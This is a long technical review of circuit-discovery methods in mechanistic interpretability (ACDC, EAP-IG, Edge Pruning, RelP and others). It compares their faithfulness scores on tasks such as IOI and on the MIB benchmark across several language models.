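Li and Janson compared UGS, ACDC, EAP and HardConcrete Gradient Sampling (HCGS) on IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 Small. HCGS puts gates on edges and samples them from the hard concrete distribution, as Edge Pruning does. They did not include Edge Pruning itself.

For each method, they plotted the circuit's loss (its KL divergence from the full model) against its number of edges. They did this with mean, counterfactual, optimal, and resample ablation, the last of which replaces a component's value with its value on another prompt drawn at random. On both tasks and with all four ablations, UGS found the circuits with the lowest loss at any given number of edges.

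With counterfactual ablation on IOI, UGS found a circuit with 385 edges and a loss of 0.220. The smallest ACDC circuit with a similar loss had about 800 edges, and the best ACDC circuit of similar size had a loss of about 0.42.

The curves for optimal ablation compare the methods less fairly. ACDC and EAP can't search with optimal ablation directly, so Li and Janson used it to test circuits that these methods had found with counterfactual ablation, whereas UGS and HCGS trained their constants and gates together. With the other three ablations, each method was searched and tested with the same ablation, and UGS still performed best.

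UGS beat HCGS, which suggests that it might also beat Edge Pruning, but we can't confirm this from the published scores. Two papers tested ACDC on IOI in GPT-2 Small, using counterfactual ablation and KL divergence. Its divergence was about 0.42 with roughly 385 edges in Li and Janson's test and 0.92 with 1,100 edges in Bhaskar and colleagues' test, although a larger circuit should have a lower divergence. Li and Janson made their counterfactual prompts by swapping in random names, while Bhaskar and colleagues took the values from another example in the dataset. Since ACDC's results differ so much between the two papers, comparing UGS's score from one with Edge Pruning's from the other would mean little.

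### Why MIB hardly registers a lead in small circuits

These 2024 results are hard to reconcile with MIB, where UGS ranks near plain EAP. Circuit size may partly explain the difference. Learned masks won with circuits of about 1% to 3% of the edges, and circuits this small have little effect on MIB's scores. Raising a method's faithfulness from 0.5 to 0.9 at every size up to 2% would improve its CMD by only about 0.01.

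Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that on IOI in GPT-2 Small, with counterfactual ablation, EAP-IG needed 6,498 edges to reach a faithfulness of 0.85 on validation prompts, about 25 times as many as Edge Pruning. The exact ratio may depend on which sizes they tried, because 6,498 edges is also one of MIB's fixed sizes. If the next smaller size they tried was MIB's 10% circuit, EAP-IG might have needed only slightly more than 3,249 edges, still 12 times as many as Edge Pruning.

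Hanna and colleagues found the same weakness in 2024, when EAP-IG's faithfulness on IOI levelled off near 0.6 in circuits of up to 1,000 edges. But in MIB, EAP-IG-inputs has a CMD of 0.03 on this task and model, the same as UGS.

Zhang and colleagues gave Edge Pruning plenty of data, training it on 13,000 examples with three random seeds for each target size. A mask method can do much worse with less training. In Geng and colleagues' comparison, Edge-SP came last on IOI and acronyms after training on 100 prompts for at most 300 updates, a tenth of the 3,000 that Bhaskar and colleagues used for Edge Pruning.

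### ACDC against EAP-IG in five Pythia models

ACDC's strongest result comes from Makou and colleagues' 2026 experiments on Pythia, a family of language models that differ mainly in size. The task is to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. The counterfactual prompt replaces the repeated five words with other random words, so it gives no clue about which word to copy.

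Makou and colleagues tested whether models use different circuits for common and rare words. They ran ACDC on words from four frequency bands and on a mixture, with three datasets for each, which gave 15 circuits per model. As a check, they computed EAP-IG scores with ten interpolation steps on the same 15 datasets and kept the same number of top-scoring edges as ACDC.

The table shows how often each circuit's most likely next token was correct. Edges outside the circuit carried their counterfactual values. The last two columns show the smallest tested EAP-IG circuit that kept at least half of the full model's accuracy.

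| Model | ACDC's share of edges | Full model | ACDC | EAP-IG, same size | EAP-IG, size relative to ACDC | EAP-IG, accuracy at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 49% | 42% | 24% | 1.5× | 36% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 96% | 92% | 15% | 2× | 49% |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 99% | 96% | 9% | 3× | 58% |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 99% | 93% | 6% | 3× | 58% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 98% | 88% | 2% | 5× | 60% |

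Makou and colleagues report that, at equal size, EAP-IG's circuits in the four larger models reach 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's reach 79–99%. They state that EAP-IG needs 1.5 to 5 times as many edges for comparable faithfulness, but this understates the gap. In Pythia-1.4B, EAP-IG reaches only 60% with five times as many edges as ACDC, which reaches 88%.

The choice of circuit size may have helped ACDC. Makou and colleagues tried eleven thresholds for each model, filtered out circuits that were not faithful enough, and picked one of the rest by hand. So they compared the methods at a size where they already knew ACDC did well. This could make the gap larger than it would be at other sizes, but it seems unlikely to explain a difference of 88% against 2%.

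The way they built the EAP-IG circuits may also be a cause. As they point out, the top-scoring edges need not form connected paths from input to output. ACDC is less prone to this problem because it checks the whole remaining circuit each time it removes an edge. They did not try a greedy search back from the output, which would have kept EAP-IG's circuits connected. Zhang and colleagues did use the search from Hanna and colleagues' paper, and EAP-IG still needed 20% of GPT-2's edges on IOI, so disconnected edges are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

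The accuracy measure is also strict, because it gives a circuit credit only when the right word beats every other word in the vocabulary, whereas MIB's logit difference gives credit for raising the right word above one particular wrong word. This strictness suits ACDC, which uses KL divergence in its search to preserve the whole output distribution.

Percentages of edges are not comparable between these models and GPT-2. Pythia-160M has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 Small, but only 11,467 edges in this study. The count is lower because Makou and colleagues count a head's query, key and value inputs together, and because Pythia runs a layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so no edges connect them.

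### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

Makou and colleagues tested their circuits in two ways. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry their normal values. In source-level evaluation, every outgoing edge of a component stays active if the method selected at least one of them.

A first-layer head in GPT-2 Small has 409 outgoing edges. If a method selects three of them, edge-level evaluation keeps only those three, while source-level evaluation keeps all 409 but still counts them as three in the circuit's size.

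To measure the effect, they took the edges that ACDC selected in all five frequency conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, these shared edges had an accuracy of 12% with edge-level evaluation and about 97% with source-level evaluation, a difference of 85 percentage points. The difference was smallest in Pythia-70M, at 22 points.

These figures come from only part of ACDC's circuits, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. A complete ACDC circuit already has 88% accuracy in Pythia-1.4B, so extra edges could add at most 12 points. The 85 points therefore can't be used to correct other papers' scores.

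Source-level evaluation could still change which method wins. Suppose two methods each select 100 edges, one from 10 components and the other from 60. Source-level evaluation keeps all the outgoing edges of those components, so the second method is scored with many more edges than the first. Makou and colleagues did not publish source-level scores for EAP-IG, so we don't know how much of ACDC's lead would remain. The lead in the table comes from edge-level evaluation, which switches each edge on or off separately, as MIB does when a method scores edges.

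### ACDC in last place

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a software library with thirteen discovery methods, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They tested six of these methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small, using 256 prompts to find the circuits and 256 to evaluate them. All six had to select whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks).

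EAP-GP replaces EAP-IG's straight path between the two prompts with one that follows the model's gradients. IBCircuit is a learned mask that needs no counterfactual prompts. CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and propagates both through the network in a forward pass.

The patching score is the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers when everything outside it has counterfactual values. The ablation score is the same share when everything outside the circuit is zero. The fourth column shows how many of 15 heads from the hand-found circuit are among a method's 15 highest-scoring components.

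| Method | Patching | Ablation | Hand-found heads | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 |

ACDC is last on both scores and by far the slowest. IBCircuit, the only learned mask, is fifth on patching and third on ablation. It was trained without the counterfactual prompts, which may be why it did worse on patching, which uses them.

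Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's low scores to how they converted its output, not to its search. ACDC returns a set of edges whose size depends on the threshold, and they had to turn this into a fixed number of components. They ran each method only once, and they say they do not intend the results as a universal ranking.

Their explanation is plausible, since ACDC decides only whether to keep or remove each edge and its output doesn't naturally rank components. Its top 15 components in this test included all twelve heads of layer 10 and no MLP blocks. It would be odd if every head in one layer mattered so much for IOI, so the pattern looks more like an artifact of how the software ordered the components.

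The number of components also suggests a faulty conversion more than a slightly inferior search. Seth and colleagues set the sparsity to 0.3, which left about 70% of the components in the circuit in their tests on Llama and Qwen models. If the same share remained in GPT-2 Small, the circuit had roughly 109 of 156 components. In a separate test on the same task, EAP-IG's circuit scored only 2.1 times as high as the same number of random components. ACDC scored about a fifth as high as EAP-IG on patching, so its selection may well have been worse than random.

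But Seth and colleagues did not test the explanation, which would have required scoring ACDC's original edges as well.

### Which differences could reverse ACDC's rank?

The two 2026 comparisons differ in almost every choice that affects a method's score.

| Choice | Makou and colleagues | Seth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia, 70M to 1.4B | GPT-2 Small |
| Task | Copying a word | IOI |
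| What the circuit consists of | Edges | Whole components |
| Average circuit size | 3–31% of edges | Probably about 70% of components |
| How they set ACDC's size | Threshold tuned for each model | Fixed number of components |
| ACDC's search metric | KL divergence | Logit difference |
| Ablation in the test | Counterfactual | Counterfactual and zero |
| Score | Accuracy over the whole vocabulary | Logit difference recovered |
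| Circuits per method | 15 for each model | 1 |

The model and the task alone can't explain why ACDC ranked last. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, ACDC's circuits were far more faithful than EAP's in Bhaskar and colleagues' test. In Zhang and colleagues' study, ACDC's 402-edge circuit was nearly as faithful as an EAP-IG circuit 16 times as large.

The ablation used in the test doesn't explain ACDC's low rank either. Seth and colleagues scored the same circuits with counterfactual values and with zeros, and ACDC came last both times. Changing the ablation did reorder other methods. EAP-GP, for example, fell from a tie for first to fifth.

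Tests of the search metric on its own have given conflicting results. Switching ACDC from KL divergence to logit difference on IOI lowered its AUC sharply in Conmy and colleagues' test but hardly at all in the later *PAHQ* rerun. Both tests measured overlap with a hand-found circuit, so they provide little evidence about how the search metric affects faithfulness. Logit difference may have hurt ACDC in CircuitKIT, but these tests don't establish that it did.

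Geng and colleagues' comparison is the best evidence on fixed circuit size. They gave every method the same 100 prompts and up to 30 minutes per run, and compared circuits of equal size. To get ACDC circuits of the required size, they used the order in which ACDC removed edges. Averaged over the four language-model tasks, ACDC's circuits agreed with the full model on 78.7% of prompts and EAP-IG's on 78.8%. Each method was ahead on two tasks, and ACDC beat plain EAP on all four.

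So a fixed size does not ruin ACDC's results if the circuit follows ACDC's own order of removal. The most likely reason for its poor results in CircuitKIT is therefore the conversion from edges to components. *IBCircuit* (2026), which introduced the mask method of that name, also uses ACDC to select components but notes that ACDC was designed for edges. ACDC spends most of its computing time collecting information about individual edges, and a component circuit discards that information when it keeps every connection between the selected components.

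The same comparison makes ACDC's large lead in Pythia harder to explain. ACDC and EAP-IG tie in Geng and colleagues' test, where circuit size and data are equal, but they are 86 points apart in Pythia-1.4B. The gap in Pythia widens from 18 points at 70M parameters to 77 at 160M, then levels off at 86 or 87 in the three largest models. Circuit size, the number of possible paths and perhaps gradient quality also differ between the models, and nobody has separated their effects. Geng and colleagues also used 30 interpolation steps for EAP-IG on the language-model tasks, while Makou and colleagues used ten.

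The version of ACDC may matter as well. Makou and colleagues switched from the original software to a newer implementation because the original's scores collapsed on Pythia. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) confirms that ACDC's circuits depend on the order in which it visits the edges. It also finds that the choice of training loss affects how much Edge Pruning's circuits vary. On IOI, the least similar pair of circuits from different runs shared 34% of their combined edges after training on KL divergence, but only 6% after training on cross-entropy.

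Two small experiments would resolve much of the conflict. One is to score ACDC's edges in CircuitKIT before and after converting them to components. The other is to rebuild the EAP-IG circuits in Pythia with a greedy search and score them at the same size as ACDC's circuits.

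## Do newer and combined methods beat the 2025 baselines?

EAP-IG-inputs has the best averages among MIB's baselines. Several newer methods have beaten it in some of the benchmark's settings, but none of those described here has done so in all eleven, and only one has scores for more than six. The best results so far come from a second-order correction to attribution patching, which did better on both CPR and CMD in five of six settings.

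### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting neural language models, ran a competition on MIB in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. The rules required scores for only three combinations of model and task, and two teams submitted little more than that. The table shows scores for the three required combinations on the private test set. Higher CPR and lower CMD are better.

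| Method | IOI, GPT-2: CPR | CMD | IOI, Qwen-2.5: CPR | CMD | MCQA, Qwen-2.5: CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.73 | 0.01 | 1.15 | 0.05 |
| Average of three EAP methods | 2.11 | 0.02 | 1.88 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 2.37 | 0.03 | 1.71 | 0.02 | 1.16 | 0.07 |
| Hybrid of the two above | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 | 1.19 | 0.04 |
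| Improved edge selection | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.08 |
| Path scoring (IPE) | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The baseline scores come from Mondorf and colleagues, one of the three teams. The organisers, Arad and colleagues, list slightly different scores that match MIB's public test, such as a CPR of 1.85 on IOI in GPT-2. They also list the last CMD score for IPE, 0.54, under arithmetic in Llama-3.1, but the corresponding CPR score is under MCQA in Qwen-2.5, so the CMD score probably belongs there too.

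Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly wins, because the best one depends on the metric. They did not compare running times, and they warn that a missing score doesn't necessarily mean a method was too slow, since the team may have lacked GPUs before the deadline. The leaderboard has stayed open, and Arora and colleagues report that the learned mask MAttr has since taken first place on CPR.

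### Averaging scores and giving a mask a head start

Mondorf and colleagues suspected that discovery methods are biased towards different parts of a model, and that combining several would therefore cancel some of the errors. Their parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations. This plain average worked better than weighted averages, the maximum or the minimum.

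Averaging several methods can give better results than any of them alone. On the public test for IOI in Qwen-2.5, the three methods have CPRs of 0.26, 1.63 and 1.63, and the averaged method has a CPR of 1.83. But on MCQA in the same model, the averaged method gets 0.99, while EAP-IG-inputs alone gets 1.16.

The sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG-inputs to choose the starting values for Edge Pruning:

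1. Take the absolute EAP-IG score of every edge and rank the edges within each layer.
2. Turn each rank into a starting probability that the edge's gate is open.
3. Train the gates for 1,000 steps.
4. Give each final gate value a plus or minus sign, taken either from the original EAP-IG score or from the gradient of a metric with respect to the gate.

The last step matters for CPR, where unsigned scores hold UGS back.

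Almost all of the sequential ensemble's gain is on IOI in GPT-2, where its CPR is 0.48 higher than the baseline's. On the two Qwen-2.5 tasks, the differences are −0.02 and 0.01. The signs came from gradients in the GPT-2 run and from EAP-IG in the Qwen runs, so either the model or the source of the signs could explain why the gains differ. Without a result for Edge Pruning with ordinary starting values, we also can't tell how much the ensemble's starting values contribute.

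The hybrid averages all four sets of scores with equal weight. This is crude, as Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge, because a gate value and an EAP score measure different things. Suppose one edge has EAP scores of 0.3 from all three methods and a closed gate (0), while another has EAP scores of 0.02 and an open gate (1). The averages are 0.225 and 0.265, so the second edge ranks higher even though it scores near zero on three of the four methods.

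Even so, the hybrid has the best CPR in all three settings, averaging 1.83 against the baseline's 1.59. On CMD, it shows no clear improvement. Both averages round to 0.03, and the baseline's is slightly lower before rounding, although Mondorf and colleagues describe the hybrid's as the lowest on the leaderboard.

The tuning may have favoured CPR. For each model and task, the team searched for the Edge Pruning settings that minimised CMD − CPR on validation prompts, while the baseline had no such tuning. The best methods can improve CMD by only a few hundredths here, whereas CPR can rise by several tenths, so minimising the difference mostly meant raising CPR.

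### Choosing edges more carefully

Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they used them to select edges. One of their three techniques, discussed earlier along with MIB's scoring rules, reserves a share of each circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores. Another filters out unreliable edges, and the third runs an exact search for the best circuit.

The filter addresses the fact that an edge's score can change sign from one sample of prompts to another. Across ten samples, this happened to 9.1% of edges on IOI in GPT-2 and 6.5% on MCQA in Qwen-2.5, leaving out edges with average scores near zero. To find such edges, Nikankin and colleagues use bootstrapping: they draw prompts from the training set with replacement until they have a new set of the same size, compute all the scores, and repeat this τ = 10 times. For an edge whose scores have mean μ and standard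 deviation σ, they calculate the interval

μ ± 1.96 · σ / √τ

and keep the edge only if the whole interval lies on one side of a threshold. With a threshold of zero, an edge with μ = 0.02 and σ = 0.05 has an interval from −0.011 to 0.051, so the filter removes it. An edge with μ = 0.10 and the same σ stays.

Dividing by √τ makes this interval too narrow, because the spread of bootstrap scores already estimates how uncertain the edge's score is. It also makes the filter weaker with every extra resample. With τ = 1,000, the first edge would have an interval from 0.017 to 0.023 and would pass, although its score would be no more reliable than before.

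The exact search treats circuit selection as an integer linear programme, a type of optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers. If a(e) is the score of edge e, and x(e) is 1 when the circuit includes the edge and 0 when it doesn't, the task is to

maximise Σ a(e) · x(e), subject to Σ x(e) ≤ k,

where k is the number of edges allowed. Further constraints require every component in the circuit to have at least one incoming and one outgoing edge, apart from the input and the output.

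The greedy search can return an empty circuit even when a valid one exists. Suppose the circuit may have only two edges, and the output receives an edge from component A with a score of 5 and one from component B with a score of 4. The edge from the input to A scores 0.1, and the edge from the input to B scores 3. The greedy search starts at the output and takes the edges from A and B, which reaches the limit. Neither component then has an input, so the clean-up step deletes both. The exact search finds the path from the input through B to the output, with a total score of 7.

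In real models, the gains in faithfulness were small. On the public test, Nikankin and colleagues compared their chosen combinations with the greedy baseline in six settings. CMD and CPR each improved in four settings and got worse in two. CMD improved by at most 0.003 and worsened by up to 0.010. The paper describes this as an improvement in almost all settings, which somewhat overstates the result.

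The entry that Arad and colleagues list covers nine settings, more than any other entry in the competition. It has a higher CPR than EAP-IG-inputs in seven of them, based on scores in the same tables. Its CMD is better than the baseline's in three settings, tied in three and worse in three. It does much worse on MCQA in Llama-3.1, where its CMD is 0.45 and the baseline's is 0.14. Over the other eight settings, its CMD averages 0.034 and the baseline's averages 0.035.

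Even the lead on CPR may come partly from comparing private scores with public ones. In the three settings where Mondorf and colleagues give the baseline's private scores, improved edge selection never beats the baseline on either metric.

Nobody has explained the 0.45, but the filter is a plausible cause. In validation tests, adding the filter to the greedy search raised CMD from 0.03 to 0.28 on IOI in Qwen-2.5 and from 0.14 to 0.33 on MCQA, though it lowered CMD from 0.056 to 0.035 on IOI in Gemma-2. The filter may do harm because edges with unstable signs can still matter to the model's output. Nikankin and colleagues left the filter out of their preferred combination for CMD, so it can explain the 0.45 only if the Llama-3.1 circuits included it, as the entry's name ("ILP + PNR + Bootstrapping") suggests.

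### Scoring whole paths

The third team, Brunello and colleagues, developed Isolating Path Effects (IPE), which scores entire paths from the input embeddings to the output logits. Arad and colleagues explain that IPE changes the values passed along a path to remove only that path's effect, or to replace it with the effect the counterfactual prompt would have had.

Patching an edge can't measure the effect of each path separately, because many paths share the edge. Suppose head A sends its output to head B, which sends its output to C and D. The path through C raises the logit difference by 3, and the path through D lowers it by 3. Patching the edge from A to B changes both paths at once, so the measured effect is zero. Scoring the paths separately gives 3 and −3.

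GPT-2 Small has about 10¹⁷ paths, so any practical method has to search selectively. In each of its 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them (13 options), and then go through the MLP block or skip it (2 options), which gives 26 options per layer. MIB also tests circuits made of edges, which can't represent every set of paths. For example, a circuit that contains A→B→C and E→B→D must also contain A→B→D.

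IPE and exact edge patching both measure the effects of real interventions instead of estimating them from gradients, and their results are similar. Both do very well on IOI in GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR above 2.2, and both fail in Qwen-2.5, where their CMDs on IOI are 0.57 and 0.49. The similarity may be a coincidence, but whether they have a common problem in Qwen-2.5, such as too few prompts, is worth checking.

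### Relevance patching

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) change the gradient itself. Relevance patching (RelP) scores a component as

(z − z′) · ρ,

where z and z′ are its outputs on the clean and counterfactual prompts. Attribution patching has the same form, with the ordinary gradient in place of ρ. RelP takes ρ from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes a network's output backwards and divides it among the components that contributed to it. The cost is the same as for attribution patching.

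In practice, the software runs an ordinary backward pass but treats certain quantities as constants:

| Part of the model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Treat the divisor that rescales the vector as a constant |
| Activation function | Treat the function as the input times a constant |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| Multiplication of two signals | Halve the gradient |

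The second rule helps where the gradient is flat. Many recent models use the SiLU function, x · σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = −1.28, SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.28, so its slope is zero. If the counterfactual value is 0, where SiLU is also 0, attribution patching estimates the effect as −1.28 × 0 = 0. RelP holds σ(x) at 0.22 and gets −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which is correct. RelP isn't always exact. If the counterfactual value is 1, the true effect is −1.01 and RelP gives −0.50, which is still closer than attribution patching's estimate of 0.

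The last rule prevents double counting. If a layer multiplies a signal by itself, an input of 3 gives an output of 9. The gradient at 3 is 6, so input times gradient is 18, twice the output. Halving the gradient corrects this.

The attention rule treats attention weights as constants, so no relevance flows back through the queries and keys that determine them. Taken literally, the rule gives every edge into a query or a key a score of zero. Those edges matter on IOI, where one group of heads controls which name a later group attends to.

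Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models by correlating its scores with those from activation patching. RelP generally did better than attribution patching, with the largest gaps for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's correlation was 0.006 and RelP's was 0.956. These correlations measure how well RelP estimates individual effects, but not how well the resulting circuits work.

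The MIB scores come from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, whose researchers developed the same method concurrently. They tested it only on Llama-3.1 and only by CMD (lower is better):

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | MCQA | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.084 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.080 |
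| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.096 |

The table doesn't support the paper's claim that RelP is the best attribution method on MIB. RelP has the lowest score outright only on ARC Challenge, and plain EAP has a slightly better average. The comparison also favours RelP, because its scores are for the best of several variants, while the baseline scores are copied from MIB. One of the variants takes multiple steps, so these results may have needed more compute than a single backward pass.

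RelP scores 0.15 on ARC Challenge, the hardest setting in the benchmark, which is better than any MIB baseline. It scores 0.01 on IOI, so the attention rule does no visible harm there, at least to an average that gives large circuits most of the weight.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang's correction adds a second-order (curvature) term to attribution patching's estimate. On the curve used to introduce EAP-IG, m(z) = 4z − z², the correction gives the true effect of 4, while EAP gives 0 and five-step EAP-IG gives 3.2. The correction is exact here because the curve has no terms beyond the second order.

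Real networks do have such terms, and a large patch can make the correction overshoot. On IOI in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang measured the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. Attribution patching had an error of 22%, and the correction raised it to 47%. They therefore also split the patch δ into K equal steps and apply the correction at each:

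effect ≈ Σ [ gₖ · δ/K + ½ · (δ/K)ᵀ Hₖ (δ/K) ],

where gₖ and Hₖ are the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives at the start of step k. In theory the remaining error shrinks with K², and with five steps it fell to 18% in Pythia-410M.

They then ran MIB's public test in six settings, with these results for CPR (higher is better) and CMD (lower is better):

| Setting | EAP: CPR | CMD | EAP-IG-inputs: CPR | CMD | Correction, 1 step: CPR | CMD | Correction, 5 steps: CPR | CMD |
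|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 1.19 | 0.035 | 1.83 | 0.032 | 2.11 | 0.025 | 2.24 | 0.025 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.27 | 0.041 | 1.64 | 0.019 | 1.57 | 0.018 | 1.76 | 0.018 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 1.28 | 0.045 | 3.29 | 0.054 | 1.35 | 0.051 | 2.15 | 0.054 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.86 | 0.086 | 1.15 | 0.070 | 0.95 | 0.060 | 1.33 | 0.027 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 1.47 | 0.071 | 1.58 | 0.078 | 1.80 | 0.092 | 1.97 | 0.051 |
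| ARC Easy, Gemma-2 | 1.43 | 0.037 | 1.60 | 0.043 | 1.76 | 0.024 | 1.94 | 0.017 |

The five-step correction beats EAP and EAP-IG-inputs on both metrics in every setting except IOI in Gemma-2, where EAP-IG-inputs has a much higher CPR and EAP has the best CMD. Its average CMD across the six settings is 0.032, compared with 0.049 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.052 for EAP. Of the methods in this section, it has the strongest evidence of beating EAP-IG-inputs, because it improves both metrics and the researchers ran the baselines themselves.

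Exact edge patching's poor result in Qwen-2.5 is more likely due to something in MIB's own run, such as the small number of prompts, than to scoring edges one at a time. The correction estimates the same single-edge effects that exact patching measures, so it should have done badly too if scoring edges one at a time were the problem. The two methods score about the same in GPT-2, but on IOI in Qwen-2.5, exact patching has a CMD of 0.49 and the correction has 0.018.

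The correction has no MIB results for Llama-3.1, which is a serious limitation because that is where the ARC tasks leave the most room to improve. Zhang and Wang also left RelP out of their comparisons because it works at a different level of detail. RelP has MIB scores only for Llama-3.1 and the correction only for the other three models, so the two have no setting in common.

How much compute the method needs is also somewhat unclear. The paper claims to match integrated gradients with less compute, but it is comparing against a version of integrated gradients that treats each head separately and is far slower than EAP-IG. For edge scores in GPT-2, the reported times are 1.6 seconds for EAP, 4.9 for EAP-IG-inputs, 5.8 for the one-step correction and 4.5 for the five-step correction. Five steps should not take less time than one, so these figures are rough at best. The version in the table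 isolates each edge, and the reported times may be for a faster version.

A method can find a better circuit without estimating individual effects more accurately. GIM, a gradient correction by Edin and colleagues, was less accurate than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks when Zhang and Wang scored individual heads. Zhang and Wang point out that GIM was designed to find faithful circuits, which is a different goal.

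### Circuit Fingerprints

*Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) ranks components without gradients or interventions. The paper proposes that when a model processes an answer such as "Paris" by itself, it activates the same components that would produce that answer.

To find the circuit that favours "Paris" over "Rome", the method runs the model on each word separately and subtracts one final vector from the other to get a direction that distinguishes the answers. A component's direct score is the change in its output between the clean and counterfactual prompts, projected onto that direction. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a head's output changes by (2, 1), the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

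An edge's score depends on how important the receiving component is and how much of its relevant input comes from the sender. For attention heads, the method also divides the credit among the query, key and value. It tries all eight combinations of clean and counterfactual versions of these, then scores each of the three by its average contribution over every order in which they could be switched (its Shapley value). The method covers only the last token and leaves out layer normalisation.

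Saurez and colleagues tested four models on three tasks, skipping one task for GPT-2 because the model can't do it. On CMD, their method does worse than EAP-IG-inputs in all eleven cases, though often by only a few hundredths. It does better than plain EAP in one case, ties in three and does worse in seven. The scores support their claim that the geometry of the answers contains much of the same information, and they did not aim to beat these methods.

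### Why the same method has different CPRs in different papers

For EAP-IG-inputs on IOI in GPT-2, Saurez and colleagues report a CPR of 0.97, while MIB reports 1.85. The method, task, model and metric all have the same names. Other papers give still other values:

| Source of the EAP-IG score | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CPR: IOI, Gemma-2 | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIB | 1.85 | 1.63 | 3.20 | 0.03 |
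| Mondorf and colleagues, private test | 1.89 | 1.73 | – | 0.02 |
| Zhang and Wang | 1.83 | 1.64 | 3.29 | 0.03 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 2.49 | 2.27 | 5.62 | 0.03 |
| Saurez and colleagues | 0.97 | 1.00 | – | 0.03 |

The 0.97 probably comes from ranking the edges differently than MIB does. MIB ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. With a single ranking, the two scores would add up to about 1 unless the circuits overshot the full model. For this setting, they add up to 1.88 in MIB and 1.00 in *Circuit Fingerprints*.

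The same is true of nearly all its results. A few CPRs appear as 94.0 or 95.0, evidently percentages. Once these are converted to fractions, 32 of the 33 pairs of scores add up to between 1.00 and 1.04. The exception is a CPR of 1.50 with a CMD of 0.00. One set of circuits can't produce both scores, so this is probably a misprint. Saurez and colleagues do not describe their ranking, but the pattern suggests that they calculated CPR from the circuits meant for CMD. Capping faithfulness at 1 could produce similar numbers, but then no sum should reach 1.04.

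A CPR calculated this way adds almost no information beyond CMD, and it isn't comparable with MIB's CPR. The Circuit Fingerprints paper reports nearly the same CPR for its own method (0.98) and EAP-IG-inputs (0.97). Comparing that 0.98 with MIB's 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs would make Circuit Fingerprints look far behind.

Nikankin and colleagues ranked edges by signed score for CPR, so their high values need another explanation. The test prompts can't explain the difference, since the baseline scores 1.85 on the public test and 1.89 on the private one. Their greedy construction, the number of prompts, or the variant of EAP-IG could contribute.

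A published CPR is therefore safe to compare only with a baseline that the same researchers ran with the same code. If a paper's CPR and CMD add up to close to 1 for methods that overshoot in MIB, its scores probably don't follow MIB's rules.

CMD is steadier on IOI in GPT-2, where all five sources report 0.02 or 0.03, but it varies in other settings. On MCQA in Qwen-2.5, the scores for EAP-IG range from 0.05 to 0.18. For plain EAP on IOI in Qwen-2.5, MIB reports 0.15 but Zhang and Wang report 0.04. Using 0.04 instead of 0.15 would lower plain EAP's mean CMD over the eleven settings from 0.075 to 0.065, just ahead of EAP-IG-inputs at 0.068.

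## How large must a gap between two methods be to mean anything?

MIB's tables give no error bars, so a reader can't tell whether a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 in CMD would appear again in a second run. The scores have only two decimals, so a listed gap of 0.01 can be anything from almost 0 to almost 0.02. A method's average could also change with the tasks and models in the benchmark, the prompts used to find the circuits, or the prompts used to test them.

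### Would the order survive other tasks and models?

The published scores allow a rough answer if one treats MIB's eleven settings as a sample of the settings it could have included. Take the difference between two methods' scores in each setting. If the n differences have mean d and standard deviation s, the 95% interval for the average difference is

d ± t · s / √n,

where t is 2.23 for eleven settings and 2.57 for six. In the table, a positive difference favours the first method.

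| Comparison | Score | Settings | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs and EAP | CMD | 11 | 0.007 | −0.024 to 0.038 |
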